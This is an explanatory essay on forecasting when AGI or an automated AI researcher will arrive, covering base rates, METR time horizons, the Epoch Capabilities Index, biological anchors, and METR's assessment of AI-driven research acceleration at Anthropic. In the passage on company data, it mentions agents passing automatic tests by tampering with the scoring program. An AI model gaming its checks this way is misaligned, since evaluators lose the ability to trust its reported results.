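Davidson sets his base-rate method aside when a date has already been announced, as with a new iPhone. He also sets it aside when people can measure both how far a project has come and how fast it is moving, as they could with the number of transistors on a chip. Projects with obvious warning signs are another exception. A large settlement on Mars would take years of visible preparation, so the absence of that preparation rules out a settlement next year.

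AGI meets these conditions only in part. Tests show how quickly AI systems are improving, but there is no agreed measure of how far they are from AGI. Forecasts for the next few years should probably give direct measurement much more weight than the base rate, whether it raises or lowers the probability. In 2021 Davidson thought that it lowered the probability, because the best systems were so far from AGI. The base rate deserves more weight in forecasts for dates decades away, because present trends may not last that long.

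A base rate can also be a check on how much evidence a forecast needs. Karnofsky used Davidson's results this way in *AI Timelines*. He concluded that transformative AI arriving soon should not be too surprising, because AI has a short history and investment in it is growing fast. He gave transformative AI a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060. His 2060 figure is well above Davidson's 13% because he also drew on surveys and on estimates of the compute required.

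### How to spot a misused base rate

A quick way to test a base-rate calculation is to run it from its first year. If it gives even odds of AGI in 1956, or of a new building collapsing within twelve months, its later figures are too high as well. Another test is to apply the same method to other ambitious projects. If it gives ten technologies the same chances as AGI, those chances should not add up to a revolution every few years.

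Sceptics misuse base rates too, usually by arguing that AGI can't be near because people have tried and failed to build it for 70 years. Davidson found in 2021 that past failure alone could not justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5%. A lower figure requires either an initial belief that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years or evidence about current systems, and forecasters should say which they are relying on.

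Using the figure for a different event, such as AI changing society, is also a mistake. Davidson admits that his method's result would barely change if the definition of AGI were slightly easier or harder to meet.

The hardest error to notice is counting the same evidence twice. If a trial is defined as a 1% increase in compute, growth in compute already raises the base rate, and a forecaster who raises the result again because compute is growing counts that growth twice. Someone who plans to extrapolate AI's measured progress next should therefore start from the calendar-year figures, which at Davidson's central setting are about 3% before 2037 and 1% for 2037 to 2041.

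## Extrapolating measured progress

The calendar-year base rate does not reflect how much AI systems have improved. To add that evidence, a forecaster needs a measure of progress that grows at a fairly steady rate, its value today, and the value that would mean the forecast event had happened.

Forecasters use the task time horizon more than any other measure. It is the length of the tasks that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and their co-authors (2025) introduced it at METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit.

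### How METR measures a task time horizon

1. METR assembles tasks of very different lengths, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which a program can score automatically.
2. People with relevant expertise do the tasks, and METR records how long they take. It estimates the time for tasks that nobody has done.
3. An AI system attempts the same tasks, and METR records how often it succeeds.
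4. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success on short tasks to near 0% on long ones.
5. The task time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter version.

In the usual form of this curve, the odds of success on a task that takes people time *t* are (*h*/*t*)ᵏ, where *h* is the 50% task time horizon and *k* is the steepness of the curve. The best models in METR's original paper had a time horizon of about an hour at 50% success and fifteen minutes at 80%, according to Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI*. An 80% success rate is odds of 4 to 1, and the models reached it on tasks a quarter as long, so *k* was about 1. The same curve gives a time horizon of about three minutes at 95% success, and Epoch AI points out that real work often requires 95% or more.

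The human times come from people who are new to the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably need less time.

Most of the figures below come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The Claude Opus 4.5 figure comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a co-author of the METR paper. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) says the error is usually a factor of about two in each direction, and larger for recent models. The first three ranges in the table apply that rule of thumb.

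| Model | Date | 50% task time horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | About 2 to 8 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | About 20 to 80 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | About 1.5 to 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes | Wider than a factor of two |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours | No reliable upper limit |

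The last two rows are so uncertain because the models solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. To find where a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it used for Mythos. In March 2026, METR corrected its statistical modelling, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20% (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*).

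### How fast it doubles

Ziegler and colleagues found that the task time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's revised tasks of January 2026, puts the more recent doubling time at about three and a half months. Doubling every seven months is roughly a threefold increase per year, while doubling every three and a half months is more than a tenfold increase.

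The AI Futures Project made a similar revision. Its forecasters used a doubling time of five and a half months in December 2025. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had shortened this to four months and Lifland to four and a half, because METR's revised trend was faster and new models had kept up with it (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

METR has since published longer tasks. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results for publicly available models on skills relevant to AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand, but they fit the earlier ones well. Starting from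 12 hours in February, task length would have reached 40 hours by Astra's release in September if it doubled every four months, but only 24 hours if it doubled every seven.

The weak point is probably the measure of how long the tasks take people. In its January revision, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. The November tasks are longer, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes their human times as estimates too.

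In the November tests, the models did much worse on work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So a system with a task time horizon of a week can't do everything that a person does in a week.

### A broader index, and a test for acceleration

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks, 37 by one count in spring 2026, into a single score. By Epoch AI's figures, the best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates the recent trend at about 14 points a year.

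Nobody knows what score AGI would get, so the ECI cannot give a date by itself, but it is a useful check on METR's narrower measure. Among the models that METR has tested, about five ECI points have gone with each doubling of the 80% task time horizon. At 14 points a year, that means a doubling every four months or so. (The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the exchange rate comes from METR's own results.)

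Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up, using the ECI, METR's 50% task time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It compared eight kinds of curve on each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to only the earlier results, checked how well it predicted results over the next six months, then added another result and repeated the test.

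Three of the four measures had accelerated. A pair of straight lines predicted them best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. This suggests that progress sped up once rather than continuously, although several curves with continuous acceleration did nearly as well on individual measures.

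WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on such conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Epoch AI cautions that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. METR's November results on judgement suggest that this caution was justified.

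### Turning a trend into a date

If a quantity keeps doubling at a fixed rate, then:

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present value)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings left. For example, a target of 2,000 hours, or fifty 40-hour working weeks, is close to a threshold that some forecasters use. In April, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% task time horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one year. An AI counts as an automated coder if a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

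The target of 2,000 hours is 167 times the February 2026 value of 12 hours, so reaching it requires 7.4 doublings. This would take 30 months, until mid-2028, if each doubling takes four months, or 52 months, until mid-2030, if each takes seven.

The uncertainty about Opus 4.6's true value affects the forecast less than the choice of doubling time does. If the value doubles every four months, it reaches the target around the start of 2029 from 5 hours, or in October 2027 from 66 hours. This thirteenfold range therefore moves the date by fifteen months, while changing the doubling time from four months to seven moves it by twenty-two months. METR's March correction moves the date by little more than a month at most.

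### What company data add

In 2026 OpenAI and Google published results on how well AI does real work given to it by people inside the companies. In November the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that these results show far less ability, and far slower growth, than the benchmarks do. He puts the task time horizon at 80% success at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI.

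These figures are not directly comparable with the 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The 12 hours is for 50% success on tidy test tasks, while the 16 minutes is for 80% success on whatever OpenAI's researchers needed done. Naam makes a fairer comparison by converting ECI scores into 80% task time horizons on METR's tasks. This gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times his respective figures.

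Much of Witkin's case in *Against the METR graph* rests on how METR chooses tasks. He notes, as METR acknowledges, that a program can score every task, none involves working with or competing against other agents, few require economical use of a scarce resource, and few punish a mistake. Real work often differs in all of these ways. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, mostly its staff's own peers.

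The best reply to Naam is that OpenAI's human times are for experts, while METR's are for generally skilled people. Naam accepts that an expert may finish a task up to ten times faster. If the full factor applied at OpenAI, 16 minutes of an expert's time would correspond to 160 minutes on METR's scale, and the gap would shrink from 33-fold to about threefold, which is less than two doublings. But nobody has measured the factor for OpenAI's tasks, and ten is the top of the range.

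Ambiguous tasks also make AI look worse in company data, because an agent may fail at a task that no person could have done from the same instructions. Naam has already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for this and for errors in the agents' tools, so critics who make this objection would need to show that his adjustment is too small.

How evaluators score cheating could shift the comparison in either direction. An agent sometimes passes an automatic test by tampering with the scoring program. An evaluator who counts this as a success will report a longer task time horizon than one who counts it as a failure. A researcher who needs working code would presumably reject the result if they noticed the tampering.

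Company tasks are a selected sample too, because researchers choose what to give an agent. They probably give it harder work as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. Success rates also vary widely with the kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports a 79% success rate for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the software that serves models to users.

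### The growth rate in OpenAI's own data

The starting point matters less than whether real-world ability is doubling every few months. Naam argues that OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. TechRadar gives OpenAI's success rates for two lengths of task, which allow a rough check:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
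|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on 4–8 hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. We can therefore conclude, without fitting a curve, that the length of task they could complete about a quarter to a third of the time more than doubled in seven months.

Fitting METR's kind of curve to the two rows, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths, gives a 50% task time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. That is a doubling every five months. The 80% figure rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, which is a doubling every nineteen months. (The 16 minutes matches Naam's result, but by a cruder method and without his adjustment.)

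The two rates differ because the curve became flatter. Agents improved a lot on long tasks and, if the curve is right, very little on short ones. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* saw something similar in METR's results, where the 80% series seemed to return to its earlier, slower pace after early 2025 while the 50% series kept climbing. Some METR staff suspected that noise had inflated the recent 50% figures.

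Naam's claim of slow growth therefore has some support, but little from these data. Both rows are for tasks of two hours or more, so the 80% figures depend entirely on the curve's assumed shape at lengths for which the table has no results. A small change in any of the four percentages would considerably change the nineteen-month figure.

The table below shows the range of possible dates for a 2,000-hour task. Reaching 2,000 hours from 16 minutes takes almost 13 doublings.

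| Starting point | Doubling time | Date for a 2,000-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, 50% success, METR's tasks, February 2026 | 4 months | Mid-2028 |
| The same | 7 months | Mid-2030 |
| 16 minutes, 80% success, OpenAI's own work, October 2026 | 4 months | Early 2031 |
| The same | 5 months (OpenAI's rate at 50% success) | Early 2032 |
| The same | 12 months | 2039 |
| The same | 19 months (OpenAI's rate at 80% success) | About 2047 |

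Starting from Google's 9 minutes instead of OpenAI's 16 adds less than one doubling. The growth rate matters far more. To reach 2,000 hours between 2037 and 2041, OpenAI's 80% figure would have to double every nine and a half to fourteen months. METR's 50% figure would have to double only every eighteen to twenty-six months, at most a quarter of its recent pace. Anyone who uses these trends to defend "ten to fifteen years" therefore has to argue either that progress will slow sharply or that performance on real work is the right measure and is improving much more slowly than performance on benchmarks.

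AI completing a 2,000-hour task in software or AI research is also a narrower event than AGI. These dates could be right even if AI could not yet do every desk job, which is the standard the Forecasting Research Institute's panel used.

### How an extrapolation goes wrong

- The forecaster uses a long average after the pace has changed. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast from early 2026 that the best 50% task time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would stay below about 40. Within weeks METR put Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, and Astra reportedly reached about 40 by the autumn. The sign of this error is a run of new results on the same side of the line.
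- The faster pace is temporary. *METR Time Horizons* expects a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because developers have been rapidly increasing the share of compute they spend on training by trial and reward, and that share can't keep growing. If the doubling time went from four months to seven at the end of 2026, the mid-2028 date would become autumn 2029. Successive doublings would take longer, and the change might appear in the 80% series first.
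- Growth speeds up instead. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a common argument that an AI which has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should manage several months too. A commenter replied that a junior programmer who can handle projects of several weeks is not thereby ready to lead one that takes years. AI's help with its own development could also bend the trend, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have recently improved 1.9 times as fast as before. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting at four months, the 2,000-hour date would move to the end of 2027.
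- One unusual model bends the line. Todd noted that Mythos looked like six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own index, but roughly on trend on the ECI. He thought chance or an exceptionally large training run was the likeliest explanation, and suggested checking whether Mythos reached six hours at 80% success on METR's tasks. It reached about four, according to Naam's chart. The next few releases usually show whether the trend has changed.
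- The test runs out of hard tasks. The upper end of the range then pulls away from the estimate while the lower end stays fairly close, as happened with Opus 4.6.
- Developers train for the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that published descriptions reveal the subject of each task in the set that supplies most of METR's tasks between one minute and 16 hours. Only 14 of the tasks METR uses take between an hour and a half and three and a half hours, and many of the candidates are cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises, which developers already train for. A model that had benefited from this would do noticeably worse on unpublished tasks of the same length.
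- The forecaster applies a result to a different kind of work. METR found similar task time horizons in mathematics, but ones 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. Its estimate for Claude 4.5 Sonnet making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, makes the same objection about watching a new film and discussing its plot sensibly. Separate measurements for each kind of work would reveal the error.
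- The target is reached without the expected consequences. METR has tried to measure usefulness more directly, by finding the budget at which a person and an AI system achieve the same improvement for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports a trial in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Their break-even budgets ranged from nothing to $3,300, and above those budgets human work was cheaper. Stronger models have appeared since, and when METR (2026) evaluated one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, in September, it included a version of the same exercise. If task time horizons kept doubling while these budgets barely rose, the trend would be a poor guide to when AI could take over research.

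## Modelling AI that speeds up AI research

The dates in the last section mostly assume that each doubling takes as long as the one before. Doublings may get shorter once AI does a large part of AI research, because better systems would then help produce their successors sooner. An influential early model left this effect out, but it introduced much of the accounting that later models use.

### Biological anchors

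In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, asked when somebody would be able to afford to train transformative AI. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, is the model based on brains and evolution that Epoch AI's staff later trusted most. It combines four estimates:

1. The compute that training would need with the algorithms of 2020. A human brain does perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person takes about a billion seconds to grow up, which makes 10²⁴ operations for one childhood of learning. All the nervous systems in evolutionary history may have done about 10⁴¹. Cotra put most of her weight between these extremes, on estimates for training a neural network roughly as capable as a brain.
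2. The price of compute, which she expected to halve about every two and a half years.
3. The money a developer would spend on one training run. She assumed about $1 billion in 2025, doubling every two years until it reached about 1% of the output of a large economy.
4. The efficiency of algorithms. She expected the compute needed for a given result to halve every two to three years.

Suppose the answer to the first question is 10³⁴ operations. At roughly 10¹⁷ operations per dollar in 2020, and with prices halving twice by 2025, $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025. Better algorithms make these equivalent to about four times as many. The training run still needs about six million times more, or between 22 and 23 doublings. Price, spending and algorithms together add 1.3 doublings a year, so the training run becomes affordable around 2042.

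Cotra's overall median date was about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022. Such dates are very uncertain because her biological estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. At the rates above, each extra factor of ten delays the date by two and a half years, or by about four once spending reaches its ceiling.

In this model, algorithms improve at the same pace regardless of how capable AI is at the time. That is probably wrong if AI can do a researcher's job.

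### The automated coder and its three anchors

Around the start of 2026, the AI Futures Project published a model in which AI changes the pace of AI research. Its main quantity is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better software. If a developer uses four times as much compute, and its software needs a third as much as before for the same result, effective compute has grown twelvefold.

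To predict when the automated coder will arrive, a forecaster needs to know how much effective compute it requires. Nobody can observe this, so the forecaster takes a measure that rises with effective compute and extrapolates it to the level an automated coder would presumably have. The modellers call such a measure an anchor.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead originally anchored their forecast to the task time horizon, which they admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which task length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does. People also disagree about how sharply the trend should bend upwards, and the forecast can change enormously depending on the answer.

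That bend attracted much of the published criticism of the group's earlier forecast, published with its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, because choosing such a curve settles most of the forecast before anyone looks at the measurements. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. The forecast therefore reaches any target within that time, whether it is a one-month task or a thousand-year one.

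In August 2026 the group added two more anchors, revenue and coding uplift. It presumably chose revenue because customers pay more for AI that does more useful work, though revenue also depends on prices, marketing and competition. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and that annualised revenue from its programming tool, Claude Code, had passed $2.5 billion by early February, nine months after release.

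Coding uplift, the group's preferred anchor, is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the modellers extrapolate uplift minus one. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and gives a forecast of May 2028.

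The inputs to this simple calculation are uncertain. METR's trial of AI tools measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at 4 in an April survey, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post that predates the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, estimated about 1.6 for research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic.

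The table shows the results of the same calculation, starting from August 2026, with other inputs. The ten-month column illustrates the effect of much slower growth.

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doubles every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Mid-2028 | May 2029 | Early 2032 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 | Late 2028 |

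Even the most cautious combination in the table gives a date well before 2037. If uplift starts at 2, it would have to double only about every 29 to 43 months for the automated coder to arrive between 2037 and 2041. However, an automated coder is a much narrower event than AGI, and the table assumes that uplift never stalls before it reaches 20.

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argued that coding agents had therefore more than doubled a researcher's effective output. In one common economic model, if coding is a third of the job, eight times as much code multiplies research output by the cube root of eight, which is 2. But Kwa assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If AI writes twice as many lines for the same job, the same calculation gives 1.6. Kwa acknowledged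 that colleagues at METR disagreed with him.

The three anchors gave similar dates for the automated coder, which the modellers found somewhat encouraging. However, the dates are not independent, because each anchor only sets the effective compute required, and the same model converts that into a date.

 The forecasts in the next table combine all three, and assume that developers go as fast as they technically can.

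| Forecaster | Median date for the automated coder, start of 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | 10% and 90% dates in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027, April 2030 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027, October 2070 |
| Halstead | Not given | Not given | January 2029 | January 2027, January 2050 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland work together and use the same model, yet their 90% dates are forty years apart.

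### Research taste and the feedback loop

An automated coder can write the software for any experiment, but somebody still has to decide which experiments are worth running. The modellers call this skill research taste. A superhuman AI researcher needs both skills, and the AI Futures Model connects them to progress in a loop:

1. Effective compute rises, and AI becomes better at coding and at choosing experiments.
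2. Better coding lets researchers try more ideas, up to the limit of the compute they have for experiments.
3. Better taste makes each experiment more informative.
4. The results improve the software, which raises effective compute again.

In August the modellers slowed the last step by assuming that a software improvement takes effect only once a developer has trained a model with it. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

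The loop does not necessarily make each doubling of software efficiency faster than the last, because ideas get harder to find. Suppose that AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to software efficiency, and that each doubling of the total research done so far produces *r* doublings of efficiency. Each new doubling of efficiency then needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last one, but the research goes twice as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long.

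For *r* = 1.2 this factor is about 0.89, and for *r* = 0.7 it is about 1.35. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the series runs as follows:

| | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.7 | 12 | 16.2 |
| Third | 9.5 | 12 | 21.7 |
| Fourth | 8.5 | 12 | 29.3 |
| Fifth | 7.6 | 12 | 39.4 |
| Total for ten doublings | 6 years | 10 years | 53 years |

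When *r* is above 1, progress feeds on itself and accelerates until something outside the calculation, such as a shortage of compute, stops it. When *r* is below 1, progress slows unless people keep adding chips and staff. The value of *r* is therefore a key disagreement between people who expect an explosion and people who expect a strong but ordinary technology. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham at METR wrote about a new paper that models whether the feedback could sustain itself.

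A measured speed-up doesn't determine *r*. Suppose a company's total research to date doubles every year, and then an AI makes all later research twice as fast. In the first year the total triples instead of doubling, so software improves about 1.6 times as fast as before. It improves about 1.2 times as fast in the second year and 1.1 times as fast in the third. For progress to stay at a higher rate, AI has to speed up research by a growing factor.

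This is also why Lifland and colleagues consider making overall progress 1.7 times as fast much more significant than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until November 2026, most public evidence about AI's help with AI research came from AI companies themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on access to the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), describes about fifteen staff interviews and internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

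The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

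The estimate also relies on unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three recent ones that finished training between July and October. METR did not test the unreleased models itself, and dated them by the day most employees could use them. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

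The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace. That reading is harder to defend when unreleased models are included.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

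### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

The interviews support more than one explanation. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

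In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR gave this estimate very little weight. An engineer can set up ten experiments in an afternoon but still have to wait for the compute to run them, and the experiments might not produce anything useful.

METR had been just as sceptical of a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report to argue that risk was low. In its review of the report, METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that risk was low, but based on other evidence.

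Rising inputs could explain much of the acceleration without any feedback from AI. In the simple model above, the long-run pace of software progress is *r* times the growth rate of research input. A company whose input quadruples every year therefore progresses twice as fast as one whose input doubles, even if AI contributes nothing. Anthropic's revenue has grown enough to pay for many more researchers and experiments. METR's finding about training compute does not rule out this explanation, because compute for experiments is a separate input.

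The comparison period may also be misleading. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's earlier growth could have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal growth look like an acceleration. Public scores across the industry are fairly consistent with this explanation. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, only slightly faster than the recent trend.

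The error could also run the other way. In *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, METR warns that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. Some growth rates had also risen again recently. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, although its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

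The evidence makes it likely that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research by a meaningful amount, but it supports any particular number much less strongly. The 80% figure is a guess by people who saw data that nobody else can examine.

### From METR's figures to a forecast for 2027

Simple arithmetic turns METR's figures into the estimate that the AI Futures Project used. An acceleration of 1.9 means that progress is 90% faster than before. If AI caused 80% of the increase, it made progress 72% faster, which is an AI-attributable acceleration of about 1.7. Other inputs within METR's range give quite different results:

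| Measured acceleration | If AI caused 50% of the increase | If AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest of METR's alternatives) | 1.05 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 (main analysis) | 1.45 | 1.7 |
| 2.9 (highest of METR's alternatives) | 1.95 | 2.5 |

The figure of 1.7 surprised the forecasters. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this figure meant reality was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up, of 1.15 to 1.3, during 2026.

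The group then forecast the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertainty |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
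| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027, depending on how much AI helped a year ago |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, if software progress alone can sustain the loop | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The date is later if the runs in the last row must also match an acceleration of 1.2 in May, because AI's contribution then grows more slowly in the group's model. After weighing all of this, every forecaster in the group settled on 2027, assuming no major deliberate slowdown.

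The agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than it seems, because several rows depend on information from one company and the straight-line methods assume that the recent pace is real and will last. The first four methods also leave out most or all of the feedback, so they could give dates that are too late if feedback is strong.

The February 2027 date deserves particular caution. The runs that match 1.7 were very unlikely under the model, and in the typical matching run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with public models' poor results in METR's November tests of judgement. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Anthropic's unreleased models may have better taste, but nobody outside the company has shown that they do.

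The probability a forecaster gives to an acceleration of at least 1.7 depends heavily on whether they doubt the model or the measurement. The model puts it at 4%. If METR's staff would reach a result like theirs 80% of the time when the acceleration is real and 20% of the time when it is not, their result would raise the probability only to about 14%. To raise it to 50%, the result would have to be 24 times as likely if the acceleration were real as if it were not.

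Lifland and colleagues chose to doubt the model. This is reasonable, because the 4% came from a simplified calculation with many guessed inputs, and they had never treated it as certain. But they tried to find out why the model had been wrong and reached no firm conclusion. Since one report changed the forecast this much, the next could reverse the change.

### What an outsider can check

Anyone can check the algebra of the feedback loop, the step from 1.9 to 1.7, and the public scores of released models, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the evidence METR saw but could not describe. METR wrote that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

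Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. This is a serious argument, especially for anyone who thinks the speed-up is dangerous. He also acknowledged that the redactions protect Anthropic's commercial secrets.

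There are still some reasons to trust METR's judgement. It controlled its own methods and conclusions, and it disclosed unflattering facts about the exercise. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities before METR reached a conclusion. METR added that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

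Anthropic's public statements were a poor guide to how much AI was speeding up research. In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

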